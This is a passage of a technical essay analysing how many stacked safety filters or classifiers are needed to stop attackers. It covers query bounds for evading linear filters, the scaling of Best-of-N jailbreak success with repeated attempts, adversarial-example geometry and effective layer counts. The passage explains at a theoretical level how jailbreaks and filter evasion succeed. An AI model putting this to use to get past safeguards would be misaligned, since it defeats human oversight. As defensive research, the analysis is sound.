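
Adding a second linear filter weakens the attacker's guarantee, but adding more after that, even a thousand, does not weaken it further. With one filter, the blocked region is also convex, so the fast method in the second row works and the bound is roughly d. With two or more, the blocked region is usually not convex, and the bound is roughly d⁵.

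But a polynomial number of queries can still be too many. For 3,072 pixel values, d⁵ is about 3 × 10¹⁷, far more queries than anyone could send to a real system. That is an upper bound, and in *Classifier Evasion*, Nelson, Rubinstein and colleagues listed the gap between the known upper and lower bounds as an open problem. They also noted that an attacker who sees a linear filter's numerical score can work out the whole filter from d + 1 queries. If each query returned separate scores for five such filters, the attacker could work out all five from 3,073 queries, then compute the best passing image for the attack without sending another.

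The theoretical results are weaker for text, where features don't vary continuously. Lowd and Meek found that even one linear filter is harder to analyse when every feature is a yes-or-no choice, such as whether a message contains a particular word. Deciding whether a given feature can ever affect the outcome is then NP-complete, so no known method solves every case efficiently. A spammer who counts each changed word equally can still use polynomially many queries to find a passing message with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

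That guarantee covers one filter. Lowd and Meek also describe a classifier that accepts only two combinations of choices, one the attacker already has and one the attacker wants. Every other query gets the same answer, so the attacker must make a lucky guess or search exponentially many combinations. They describe the classifier as a logical formula, but a stack of at most d linear filters can accept the same two combinations. Some filters each fix one choice, and the others force the remaining choices to change together. With yes-or-no features, adding linear filters can therefore make a search exponentially harder if the attacker can't see which filter blocked a query.

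Neural networks also fall outside the theorems because their accepted regions need not be convex. A linear probe accepts a convex region of the model's activation space, but the attacker chooses tokens, and the token sequences that lead into that region may not form a simple shape. If the accepted region consists of disconnected pieces, one piece could lie right beside the attacker's ideal input without any query revealing it. To Nelson and colleagues, efficient search of such regions seemed impossible in general unless the attacker could exploit the classifier's structure. The theory therefore doesn't show that attackers can search a modern stack with few queries, only that the number of layers alone can't establish that they would need many.

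### How success grows with repeated attempts

Some attacks on language models come close to blind search. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024), in *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, measured how the attack success rate (ASR) grows when an attacker keeps submitting random variations of the same harmful request. After N attempts, they found that

−log(ASR) ≈ aN⁻ᵇ,

where a and b are constants fitted to each model. This is a power law. When most requests have already succeeded, the left side is close to the share that has not, so if b is 0.5, for example, four times as many attempts halve that share. The curve fitted well for many models and for more than one kind of input, although GPT-4o's success rose slightly faster than a power law at the end. Hughes and colleagues used the fit to forecast success from a tenth as many samples.

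The attempts were not strictly independent. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* that the experiment drew attempts in batches of 60 and stopped at the first success or after 10,000 attempts.

Blind search can produce a power law because requests differ in q, their chance of succeeding on each attempt. If every request had the same q, the share still unbroken after N attempts would be (1−q)ᴺ, which falls exponentially. When q varies, the overall share is the average of (1−q)ᴺ over all requests. Eckhardt and Lee's formula for a stack has the same form, with layers in place of attempts. Inputs that are hard to catch keep a stack's joint pass rate high, just as requests that are hard to jailbreak keep the attacker's failure rate high.

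Suppose half of all requests succeed on 1 attempt in 100 and the other half on 1 in 10,000. The average chance is about 0.5%, and if every request had that chance, 64% would succeed within 200 attempts and nearly all within 2,000. With the mix, only 44% succeed within 200 and 59% within 2,000, because most of the easy requests succeed early and the remaining ones are mainly hard. The calculation that a blind attacker needs p⁻ᵏ tries on average also assumes that all requests are equally hard.

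Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026) later reported that the power law changes to an exponential once the number of attempts is large enough. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, argues that there was no fixed power law and that testing too few requests can cause the switch to an exponential.

Biroli tested five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters: Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Gemma-2-9B-it, two Qwen2.5 models trained to follow instructions, and a Qwen2.5 base model without that training. The two instruction-trained Qwen models were tested on 400 harmful prompts from AdvBench, a public collection. In Biroli's mathematical model, each prompt has its own baseline resistance, and each variation of the prompt adds a random barrier. Five numbers describe how the resistances and barriers are distributed for a given language model.

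The model predicts that the exponent of the supposed power law keeps rising with more attempts. In the data, it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 between 100 and 1,000 attempts, with no sign of levelling off. Doubling the attempts breaks about 7% of the remaining prompts when the exponent is 0.1, and three quarters of them when it is 2.

If the exponent keeps rising, a developer who fits a power law to a few early attempts and extrapolates will overestimate the model's safety against a long search. Biroli fitted several curves to at most 100 attempts per prompt and used them to predict the share of prompts still unbroken after up to 10,000. For the two instruction-trained Qwen models, Biroli's curve was off by a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' (2026) curve was off by factors of 1.7 and 1.9. A simple power law was off by factors of 1.4 to 20 across three ways of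 labelling answers as harmful.

Biroli attributes the switch to an exponential to the finite number of prompts. One prompt is the hardest to break, and once attackers have broken nearly all the others, the curve reflects only that prompt. If each attempt on it has the same chance of success, the curve is exponential. Biroli checked this by drawing random subsets of the prompts, and the switch came later in larger subsets, as the explanation predicts. This is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't prove that Halder and colleagues' result has the same cause. Biroli says only that a finite set of prompts is consistent with that result.

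The absolute success rates are less reliable than the shapes of the curves. Biroli's main automated judge labelled 4.4% of answers unsafe, while a stricter one labelled 0.3%. When a person checked a sample from the smaller instruction-trained Qwen model, only 14% of the answers the main judge flagged were harmful, compared with 79% of those the stricter judge flagged. Biroli's predictions held up under both judges, but the tests covered only small open models and English prompts, and they tested the models' own refusals without any filters around them.

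In Biroli's model, uneven resistance can help a defender against a long search, whereas in Eckhardt and Lee's formula, uneven difficulty always hurts a stack. For the same average barrier, a model whose resistance varies widely between requests fails sooner on the requests that are easiest to break but resists longer on the hardest. Whether this helps the developer depends on which requests are hardest, because a developer may care far more about a few requests than about all the rest.

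## Why one layer's mistakes lie close to ordinary inputs in high dimensions

An attacker often starts with a request that a layer blocks and changes it until it passes. This search is easier if a passing input lies close to the blocked one. In high dimensions, almost every input can lie close to one of a layer's mistakes, even if the layer is rarely wrong.

### Concentration of measure

Suppose an input consists of d independent numbers that each follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The input's length is the square root of the sum of the numbers' squares. Each square averages 1, so the length is close to √d. With 10,000 dimensions, √d is 100, and more than 99% of inputs have a length between 98 and 102.

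Along any single direction, though, the inputs still follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Suppose a layer makes a mistake on every input that lies more than 2.33 units from the centre in one direction. These mistakes make up 1% of all inputs. Half of all inputs lie on the same side of the centre as the mistakes, so they are within 2.33 units of a mistake, and 99% of all inputs are within 4.65 units. An attacker who knows the direction can get half of all inputs past the layer by changing each one by at most 2.3% of its length.

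It might seem that the layer would do better if its mistakes formed some other shape, such as a compact ball far from most inputs. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality rules this out. If a set of inputs has probability μ, the inputs that lie in the set or within a distance ε of it have a total probability of at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε),

where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x, and Φ⁻¹ turns a share back into the corresponding x. For μ = 1%, Φ⁻¹(μ) is −2.33. Widening the set by 2.33 therefore gives at least Φ(0), or 50%, and widening it by 4.65 gives at least 99%. As Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021) explain in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, the set that grows most slowly is one with a flat boundary, like the set of mistakes described above. No other arrangement of the same number of mistakes would keep them further from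 the rest of the inputs.

Most of the probability lies close to any set that is not too small, an effect mathematicians call concentration of measure. Random testing can easily miss these nearby mistakes, because a random change 2.33 units long spreads over all 10,000 directions and moves the input only about 0.02 units in the direction that leads to a mistake.

The inequality does not contain d, so the guaranteed distance stays the same as d grows, while the inputs get longer. The table gives values calculated from the inequality. The last column shows the largest share of inputs a layer could get wrong if half of all inputs are to stay at least a tenth of their own length away from any mistake.

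| Dimensions | Typical length | 2.33 units as a share of length | Largest share of mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 23% | 16% |
| 1,000 | 32 | 7.4% | 0.08% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 2.3% | 1 in 10²³ |

Making a layer more accurate moves its mistakes away from ordinary inputs only slowly. If its error rate falls from 1% to one in a million, it makes 10,000 times fewer mistakes, but half of all inputs still lie within 4.75 units of a mistake, about twice the distance at 1%.

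### Theorems about unavoidable adversarial examples

Real images do not follow independent bell curves. Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, studied images whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1, so that every possible image is a point in a cube with d dimensions. They assumed that a classifier assigns a given class to at most half of the cube, and that the images in this class are nowhere more than U times as dense as they would be if they filled the cube evenly. Take a random image from the class. The probability that the classifier either gets it wrong or gives a different label to some image within a distance ε is at least

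1 − U × e^(−πε²) / (2πε).

This is the version in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026), which corrects a typo in the original statement.

The proof starts from the part of the cube with other labels. This part makes up at least half of the cube, so widening it by ε covers nearly everything. Only a tiny volume of safe images remains, and an image from the class lands there with probability at most U times that volume.

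If the images fill the cube evenly, U is 1. For a picture with 3,072 pixel values, the formula then gives a probability of 99.3% at a distance of 1, equivalent to changing each value by 1.8% of the brightness range. Shafahi and colleagues also proved a result for attackers who change a few values by any amount. With U = 1, it guarantees that changing 128 of the 3,072 values is enough for 99% of images.

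The theorem also applies to perfect classifiers. In that case, the nearby image really belongs to another class, so the classes lie close together and the classifier has made no mistake.

The assumption about half of the cube matters for safeguards because a layer could block every input that does not look like an ordinary harmless request. It would then block far more than half of all possible inputs, and the theorem would no longer guarantee that a blocked input has a passing one nearby. Shafahi and colleagues describe a similar way around the theorem, in which a classifier may answer "I don't know". They warn that an attacker could still do damage by pushing images into that category, but someone trying to get a harmful request through gains nothing from having it blocked. However, such a layer would also block unusual harmless requests.

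Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, proved a more general result for inputs from any space with concentration of measure. If a classifier already makes some mistakes, for example on 1% of inputs, then half of all inputs lie within a small distance of one it actually gets wrong, and nearly all lie within a somewhat larger distance. The theorem does not apply to a classifier that makes no mistakes. It holds for many kinds of input, including spheres, bell-curve inputs, cubes and strings of independent symbols. They left open whether it holds for photographs.

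### Two spheres in 500 dimensions

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, tested the idea on an artificial task. Each point lies on one of two spheres with the same centre and radii of 1 and 1.3, and a network has to tell which sphere the point is on. The task can be solved by measuring the point's distance from the centre.

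Gilmer and colleagues trained a network on 50 million points in 500 dimensions, and it made no mistakes on 20 million new random points. They then searched for mistakes by moving each point along its own sphere, so that the correct answer never changed. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, they found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. In fewer than 100 dimensions, the search found no mistakes, though some may have existed.

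"Adversarial Spheres" also proves a limit that applies to any model. If a model is wrong on a share μ of the inner sphere, the average distance from a point on that sphere to the nearest mistake is at most about Φ⁻¹(1−μ)/√d. For one mistake in 10 million points, this limit is 0.23 in 500 dimensions. In tests on 60 networks of three designs, trained on different amounts of data, the measured distances were close to the limit whenever the error rate could be estimated. Any other model with the same error rate would therefore have had mistakes about as close or closer.

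The limit does not apply to a model that makes no mistakes, and Gilmer and colleagues trained one, using a simpler network whose boundary between the spheres is always an ellipsoid. With unlimited training data, it learned a perfect boundary. With only a million training points, it still made no mistakes on 20 million random points, but the ellipsoid had the wrong width along most of its 500 axes. These errors cancelled out on a typical point, but an attacker could choose a point along a single faulty axis, where they would not cancel.

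*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes a different way to separate the spheres. In high dimensions, two random points on a sphere of radius r are almost always about r√2 apart, which is 1.41 for the inner sphere and 1.84 for the outer one. If we link every pair of points no more than slightly over 1.41 apart, the inner points all connect to each other and the outer points stay isolated. This gives a feature that separates the spheres even when an attacker moves the points, for all but a share of them that shrinks exponentially as d grows. The result is consistent with Gilmer and colleagues' limit, because when μ shrinks exponentially with d, Φ⁻¹(1−μ) grows roughly as √d, so the limit on the distance no longer shrinks.

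### Networks that become more sensitive

All these theorems depend on how the inputs are distributed. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) instead attribute the vulnerability to the networks. They argue that higher resolution should make images easier to classify, because neighbouring pixels resemble each other more.

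An artificial neuron with d pixel values as input multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the results. Engineers usually start training with random weights, typically about 1/√d in size, which keeps the total at about the same size however many pixels there are. An attacker can raise each pixel with a positive weight by ε and lower each pixel with a negative weight by ε. These changes all push the total in the same direction, moving it by roughly d × ε/√d, or ε√d. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and move it by only about ε. The attacker therefore moves the total about 55 times as far as random noise does for 3,072 pixel values, and about 388 times as far for 150,528.

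Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that this √d growth holds for many common kinds of network before training, almost regardless of how their neurons are connected. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) also studies networks with random weights, but uses the geometric approach.

Training could in principle remove the effect. To test this, Simon-Gabriel and colleagues took CIFAR-10, a collection of 32-by-32 colour photographs in ten categories, and enlarged the pictures to as much as 256 by 256 by copying pixels. After ordinary training, the networks' sensitivity still grew with √d. Adversarial training, in which a network learns from attacked images, reduced this growth and eventually removed it, but accuracy had begun to fall by the time the growth was nearly gone.

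### Resizing an image

Copying each pixel of a picture into a block of identical pixels gives an attacker more values to change, but a classifier can average each block to recover the original picture. The extra dimensions therefore need not make the classifier harder to defend.

Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the images in MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits, by replacing each pixel with a b-by-b block of copies. They proved that every classifier for the original digits is vulnerable to changes of size ε if and only if every classifier for the enlarged digits is vulnerable to changes of size bε. The enlarged images, as vectors of pixel values, are also b times as long, so the change is the same size relative to the image.

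After adversarial training, the size of change needed to fool Shafahi and colleagues' networks doubled each time the width of the digit images doubled, as the theorem predicts. Networks trained in the ordinary way did not follow this pattern and were much easier to fool on the enlarged digits. The ordinary training therefore caused the vulnerability that came with enlargement.

Shafahi and colleagues also compared two tasks of nearly equal dimension, digits enlarged to 3,136 pixels and CIFAR-10 photographs with 3,072 pixel values. Classifiers were much more vulnerable on the photographs, with or without adversarial training. The researchers attribute at least part of this difference to the photographs' greater variety, which spreads them more widely through the cube and lowers U.

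### Whether real images are spread out enough

If the images in a class all lie in a tiny part of the cube, U can be so large that the theorem guarantees nothing. Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, show that this kind of concentration determines whether a robust classifier exists. They also point out that people recognise images quite robustly, which is hard to reconcile with a claim that no classifier can be robust.

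Pal and colleagues call such data "concentrated", which is confusing because concentration of measure describes almost the opposite situation. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues call it "localized" instead. In their account, a robust classifier can exist only if nearly all of at least one class fits into a volume that shrinks exponentially with d. The classes must also be far enough apart.

*Empirically Measuring Concentration* (Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) measures concentration in real collections of images by searching for a region that contains a given share of the images but covers as few others as possible when widened. If geometry made attacks unavoidable, every region containing that share would quickly cover many more images as it was widened.

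On CIFAR-10, researchers found a region that held 14% of the images and grew to only 29% when each pixel value could change by up to 8 of its 255 brightness steps. An adversarially trained network with a similar ordinary error rate, 13%, had failed on 53% of images under attacks of this size. On MNIST the gap was much smaller, with an estimated limit of 8.3% and an observed failure rate of 10.7%.

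Prescott and colleagues improved the search by using regions with flat boundaries. On artificial bell-curve data, their method gave 84.18%, close to the correct answer of 84.13%. On CIFAR-10, they found a region with about 5% of the images that grew to only 6.3% when each value could change by 8 steps, compared with the earlier method's estimate of 18.1%. They conclude that concentration of measure is not the main cause of vulnerability on the image collections they tested.

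The measurements are good evidence that much of the vulnerability comes from the models. They do not show that anyone can train a model that reaches these limits, because the method only constructs a favourable set of mistakes. To reach them, a real network would have to confine its mistakes to that set.

### The same pictures at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues reported a larger test in June 2026. Earlier studies had mostly used small images or artificially enlarged ones, so this one started with high-resolution pictures and shrank them to 64, 128, 256 and 400 pixels per side. The three collections were vegetable seeds in 15 classes, food in 30 classes, and AI-generated pictures that the network had to match to one of ten image generators.

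They first estimated how much space each class takes up by calculating the volume of a box that contains all its images. If that volume is e^(−λd), λ measures how tightly the class is packed. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the volume shrank faster than exponentially in d.

At 64 by 64, the average was 1.82. With that value, Shafahi and colleagues' formula guarantees nothing until the mean squared change per pixel value exceeds about 0.58, which is a change of three quarters of the brightness range for a typical value. Actual attacks on the seed pictures needed a mean squared change of less than 0.001. But the boxes may be too small. The researchers needed tens of thousands of images per class to calculate them and had only 300 originals for each kind of seed, so they produced the images by flipping, cropping and otherwise altering the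 originals.

They then trained 192 networks, one for each combination of collection, resolution, network design and approach to defence. There were four designs and four approaches to defence: ordinary training, adversarial training, image compression and noise removal. For each network, they measured the mean squared change needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. The table gives the results for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions.

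| Collection | Change needed at 64 × 64 | Change needed at 400 × 400 | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.00067 | 0.000043 | 15 times |
| Food | 0.00032 | 0.000057 | 6 times |
| AI-generated pictures | 0.000071 | 0.0000031 | 23 times |

Attacks therefore became easier to hide as resolution rose, even against the best defence tested, and the pattern was the same at other success rates. Causing one particular wrong label took two to four times as much mean squared change on average. This distinction doesn't matter for a safeguard that can only pass or block, because any change of label is the one the attacker wants.

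The larger pictures have 39 times as many pixels, and the theories predict different reductions in the mean squared change needed to cause a mistake. For bell-curve inputs, the total distance to a mistake stays the same as dimensions are added, so the mean squared change would fall by a factor of 39. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues' √d growth implies the same factor. If resolution made no difference, as in the resizing theorem, there would be no reduction. The measured reductions lie in between. Attacks on the larger pictures needed a total distance 1.3 to 2.7 times as large, while the pictures themselves, measured as vectors, were about six times as long.

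The geometric theory and the theory about networks predict the same factor, so we can't tell from these results which is right, and Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave the cause open. Shrinking a picture also complicates the interpretation because it removes fine detail as well as pixels. The effect was strongest for the AI-generated pictures, where networks may rely on faint traces that a small change can cover up.

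### What carries over to text

One way to measure a change to a text is to count the tokens it replaces. Mahloujifar and colleagues used this measure to prove a result about strings of n independent symbols. If a layer makes mistakes on a fixed share of these strings, changing a number of symbols proportional to √n is enough to turn nearly any string into one the layer gets wrong.

We can bound the distance to a mistake with the inequality that Shafahi and colleagues used for changes to a few pixels. Suppose a layer passes 1% of harmful 500-token prompts. At least half of those prompts would then be within 52 token changes of one that passes, or about 10% of the prompt. For 50,000-token prompts, 515 changes would be enough, or about 1%.

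These figures assume that tokens are independent, so replacing any token in a harmful prompt with another common one would have to leave the prompt harmful. This is far from true of real language, because most such replacements in a real request produce nonsense. Harmful prompts are a tiny share of all token strings, much as images of one kind occupy a tiny part of the cube. The theorem therefore can't establish that a real harmful prompt has another one nearby that passes the layer.

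The number of changed tokens is a poor measure of how much a request's meaning has changed. Adding the word "not" can reverse the meaning, while translating the request into another language replaces nearly every token and may leave its purpose intact. Studies of images usually limit the attacker to small changes, but someone trying to get a harmful answer from a language model can rewrite the whole prompt, as long as the answer is still useful to them. A layer may therefore be easy to get past even if every harmful prompt it wrongly allows differs from ordinary harmful requests by many tokens.

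The argument about sensitive networks carries over more directly, because a language model turns each token into a long list of numbers before processing it. A probe or classifier that takes these numbers as input could be sensitive to small changes in them for the same reason an image classifier is. But the attacker can produce only the combinations of numbers that correspond to some text, and these may not include the most damaging ones. If a model also accepts images, an attacker can adjust thousands of pixel values almost continuously, and the results from image classifiers become much more relevant.

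## How the number of layers needed grows with dimension

On the EA Forum, niplav asked how the number of layers needed grows with the number of dimensions. The answer depends on how the layers treat similar inputs and how far the attacker can change a request. The four calculations below make different assumptions about both and apply known theorems to idealised layers. They are not published findings about any real stack. They address only whether an input that passes every layer exists, not how hard it is to find.

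### Counting the texts that get through

Suppose an attacker can choose L tokens freely from a vocabulary of V tokens, which gives V^L possible texts. Suppose also that each layer passes any given text with probability p, independently of the other layers and the other texts. On average, V^L × pᵏ texts then pass all k layers. This number falls below one when

k > L × ln V / ln(1/p),

where ln is the natural logarithm.

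If each layer has a pass rate of 1%, it cuts the number of surviving texts by a factor of 100. Twenty tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 can form about 10⁹⁴ texts, so it takes about 47 layers to reduce the average number of survivors to about one. The change from many survivors to none is abrupt. With 45 layers, about 9,500 texts survive on average, while with 49 there is only about a 1 in 10,000 chance that any text survives.

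Doubling the number of free tokens doubles the number of layers needed. Improving the layers reduces that number slowly, because it depends on the logarithm of the pass rate. Cutting the pass rate from 1% to 0.01% only halves the number of layers.

Nearly all of these texts are gibberish, which a filter for improbable text could block. To count the readable ones, we need to know how much real choice a writer has at each token. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gives a figure of about 1 bit per letter for printed English, compared with 4.8 bits if all letters and the space were equally likely. *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) reports that one model's tokens averaged 4.79 characters in a collection of web pages. Together, these figures give nearly 5 bits per token, or a little over 3 nats (the same quantity measured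 with natural logarithms).

At 3 nats of entropy per token, there are about e³ᴸ readable texts of L tokens. For 20 tokens, that is about 10²⁶ texts, and the defense needs about 13 layers instead of 47. For a prompt of 1,000 tokens, it is about 10¹³⁰³ texts, and the defense needs about 650 layers.

The figure for the long prompt is probably too high. Scheibner and colleagues found that text keeps getting more predictable as a language model is given more of the preceding text, up to at least 10,000 characters, so the attacker has less choice over later tokens than earlier ones. The attacker must also use the prompt to ask for what they want, but this requirement reduces the number of layers only slightly. If only one readable text in 10¹⁰⁰ met it, the stack would still need about 600 layers.

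The assumption that each text gets a separate random draw is much more doubtful, because real layers tend to treat paraphrases alike. If there were only 10²⁰ kinds of request, and each layer passed or blocked all requests of one kind together, ten layers would be enough for a prompt of any length.

### Random linear filters

Linear filters treat similar inputs alike. Suppose an attacker starts with a blocked request and can change d numbers that describe it. Each filter passes the request only if its weighted sum of the changes exceeds a positive threshold. For now, assume the changes can be arbitrarily large. Then the thresholds don't matter, because an attacker who finds a direction of change that gives every filter a positive sum can go further in that direction until every sum exceeds its threshold.

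A theorem by the mathematician James Wendel gives the probability that k random filters leave such a direction open:

2⁻⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾ × [C(k−1, 0) + C(k−1, 1) + … + C(k−1, d−1)],

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i things from n. Kabluchko and Tarasov (2026), in *Absorption Probabilities for Random Convex Hulls*, state the two conditions it needs. Reversing the signs of any filter's weights must leave the joint distribution of the weights unchanged, so that each filter is as likely to favour a direction as its opposite. Any d filters must also have linearly independent weights, except in cases with zero probability. The filters need not be independent of each other in any other way.

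With three dimensions and six filters, the formula gives (1 + 5 + 10)/32, or exactly one half. We can check this by counting. Each filter's sum is zero on a plane through the starting point, and the six planes cut the space into 32 wedges. Each wedge has its own combination of signs for the six sums, so only 32 of the 2⁶ = 64 possible combinations occur. The first condition makes every combination equally likely to be among those 32, so the probability that all six sums are positive somewhere is one half.

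A random direction has a 1 in 64 chance of getting past all six filters. There is an even chance that some direction gets past them all, but the attacker would usually have to search for it.

*Another look at threshold phenomena for random cones* (2021) rewrites Wendel's formula as the probability of getting at most d − 1 heads in k − 1 fair coin tosses. If k = 2d, there are 2d − 1 tosses, so exactly one of heads or tails comes up at most d − 1 times. Each is equally likely to be that one, so the probability is one half. A direction that passes every filter almost certainly exists when there are far fewer than 2d filters, and almost certainly doesn't when there are far more.

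*On the probability that convex hull of random points contains the origin* (2023) shows that the switch takes place within a few multiples of √d filters on either side of 2d. For a picture with 3,072 pixel values, the probability that a passing direction exists is 99% with about 5,960 filters, 50% with 6,144 and 1% with about 6,330. With 6,144 filters, a random direction would get past all of them about once in 10¹⁸⁵⁰ tries.

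Real filters may tend to block the same directions, which helps the attacker. *Estimating the probability that a given vector is in the convex hull* (Hayakawa, Lyons and Oberhauser, 2021) cites a proof that, for independent filters whose weights follow the same continuous distribution, the chance that some direction is left open is at least the value given by Wendel's formula. Such a stack therefore needs at least 2d filters for an even chance of leaving no direction open.

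A developer may need many more filters if few of them block the attacker's best direction. Let α be the probability that a random filter blocks that direction. Hayakawa and colleagues prove that the number of filters needed for an even chance of blocking every direction lies between 1/(2α) and (3d + 1)/α. If α is 1%, a picture with 3,072 pixel values needs between 6,144 and about 922,000 filters. The number grows without limit as α approaches zero. If some disguise gets past every filter that the developer's methods can produce, α is zero and no number of filters is enough.

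A developer who chose the filters deliberately could block every direction with two filters that have exactly opposite weights, because no direction gives both a positive sum. But this pair would also block every harmless request that differs from the starting one, as would any larger set of these filters that leaves no direction open. The 2d threshold applies to filters drawn at random and does not account for false alarms.

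### A limit on how much the attacker can change

It matters a great deal that the attacker can make changes of any size. Suppose instead that the attacker can move an input by a distance of at most B, and that each input consists of d independent standard normal numbers, so its typical length is √d. If k independent layers each pass a share p of inputs, a share pᵏ passes all of them. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, the attacker can then change at least a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(pᵏ) + B) of all inputs into ones that pass every layer, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

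To keep half of all inputs out of reach, the stack must make pᵏ no larger than Φ(−B). Because Φ(−B) is always less than e^(−B²/2), this requires

k ≥ B² / (2 ln(1/p)).

If the attacker can change an input by 5% of its typical length, B is 0.05√d. The number of layers needed grows in proportion to d because B² does. With a pass rate of 1%, the formula gives about 3 layers in 10,000 dimensions, where B is 5, and about 270 in a million dimensions, where B is 50. The exact inequality can add one layer to these figures.

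If the budget stays at 5 units, the formula gives about 3 layers whether there are 10,000 dimensions or a million. More dimensions raise this minimum only if they also allow a larger budget. The minimum rises quickly with the budget. In 10,000 dimensions, doubling the budget from 5% to 10% of the typical length raises the minimum from about 3 layers to about 11.

A stack that meets this minimum may still fail, because more inputs are within reach of the surviving set if its boundary isn't flat. The minimum is also only for keeping half of inputs out of reach. Keeping 99% out of reach takes at least 6 layers in 10,000 dimensions and nearly 300 in a million dimensions.

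### Layers that give way to the same change

Independent layers can't all have the same weakness, but real ones might. Suppose that near the attacker's request, each layer has one direction in which a change affects it most, known as its gradient. The attacker must move the request a distance ε in that direction to get past the layer. Let c be the cosine of the angle between any two layers' gradients, so that c is 0 for gradients at right angles and 1 for identical ones. The smallest change that gets past all k layers has length

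ε × √(k / (1 + (k − 1)c)).

The formula follows from treating each gradient as an arrow of length 1 and adding the arrows together. Their sum has length √(k + k(k − 1)c). If a change moves the request by ε along every arrow, those movements add up to kε. The shortest change with that total points straight along the sum, and its length is kε divided by the sum's length, which gives the formula. By symmetry, this change has the same effect on every layer.

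If the gradients are at right angles, the change has length ε√k, so a developer can always add enough layers to make it exceed the attacker's budget. If c is above zero, the length never exceeds ε/√c. We can picture each gradient as a mixture of a direction shared by all the layers and a direction of its own. The shared part has length √c, so a change of ε/√c in the shared direction gets past every layer, including any the developer adds later.

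When c is 0.1, this limit is 3.16ε. If the attacker's budget is 3ε, it takes nine layers at right angles, or 81 overlapping layers, to raise the smallest successful change to exactly 3ε. If the budget is 3.2ε, no number of overlapping layers is enough.

Squaring the ratio of this length to ε gives an effective number of layers:

k / (1 + (k − 1)c).

This is how many layers at right angles would require the same change. It can't exceed 1/c, so at c = 0.1 no number of layers requires a larger change than ten layers at right angles would.

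| Layers in place | Worth at c = 0.01 | Worth at c = 0.1 | Worth at c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.8 | 3.6 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 9.2 | 5.3 | 1.8 |
| 100 | 50 | 9.2 | 1.98 |
| 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| No limit | 100 | 10 | 2 |

Gradients can also point in partly opposite directions. For example, making a prompt look more natural to one filter could make its harmful content more obvious to another. Getting past two layers whose gradients have a cosine of −0.5 requires a change of 2ε, the same as for four layers with gradients at right angles. But many layers can't all oppose each other strongly, because the average cosine between k gradients can't fall below −1/(k − 1), which is about −0.11 for ten layers. At that limit the gradients cancel out, and no change gets past all the layers.

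The same formula appears in survey statistics, with the correlation between errors in place of the cosine. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine language models from seven families that judged how pairs of sentences relate. The average correlation between their mistakes was 0.39, so the nine were equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes, and a larger panel with the same correlation could never exceed 2.6. *SynthAVE* (2026) reports about 2.6 effective votes for 21 judge configurations.

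These figures don't transfer directly to a stack. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes averaging standardised errors, whereas a stack fails only when all its layers fail together. For a rough comparison, the nine judges in Kohli's data were each wrong about 32% of the time, and all nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items. If the judges had been layers, and their mistakes had been harmful requests getting through, about 2.65 independent layers would have had the same joint pass rate.

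Neither figure gives the effective number against an attacker who changes the input step by step, because that depends on the gradients.

### Where linear growth stops

In all the calculations above, the number of independent layers needed grows roughly in proportion to the attacker's freedom. Counting readable texts gives about 0.65 layers per token at a pass rate of 1%. Random linear filters that each pass half of all directions give two layers per dimension. Limiting the attacker's changes to 5% of the input's length gives about 270 layers per million dimensions. These rates differ so much because the attacker can rewrite the whole text in the first case, make changes of any size in the second, and make only small changes in the third.

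The table shows how overlap affects this growth when an attacker can change an input by 5% of its typical length. The isoperimetric column assumes a pass rate of 1%. The other two columns assume ε = 2.326, which gives a single layer with a flat boundary the same pass rate.

| Dimensions | Minimum from the isoperimetric formula | Layers needed if gradients are at right angles | Layers needed if c = 0.1 |
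|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 20,000 | 6 | 10 | 110 |
| 100,000 | 28 | 47 | No number is enough |
| 1,000,000 | 272 | 462 | No number is enough |

With a cosine of 0.1, the attacker's budget reaches ε/√c at about 21,600 dimensions. The number of layers needed rises steeply shortly before that point, and beyond it adding layers can't keep the attacker out. The developer would instead have to reduce the overlap, make each layer harder to move, or limit the attacker's changes.

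A cosine of 0.1 is very unlikely to arise by chance in a million dimensions, where two random directions typically have a cosine of about 0.001, positive or negative. Gradients that overlapped by 0.1 would therefore need a common cause, such as similar training data. The calculation assumes that every layer responds linearly to changes in the input, but a neural network's gradient can change direction as the input changes. A change that starts in the common direction might stop working before it gets past all the layers, or the attacker might find a shorter curved route.

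### Nominal and effective dimension

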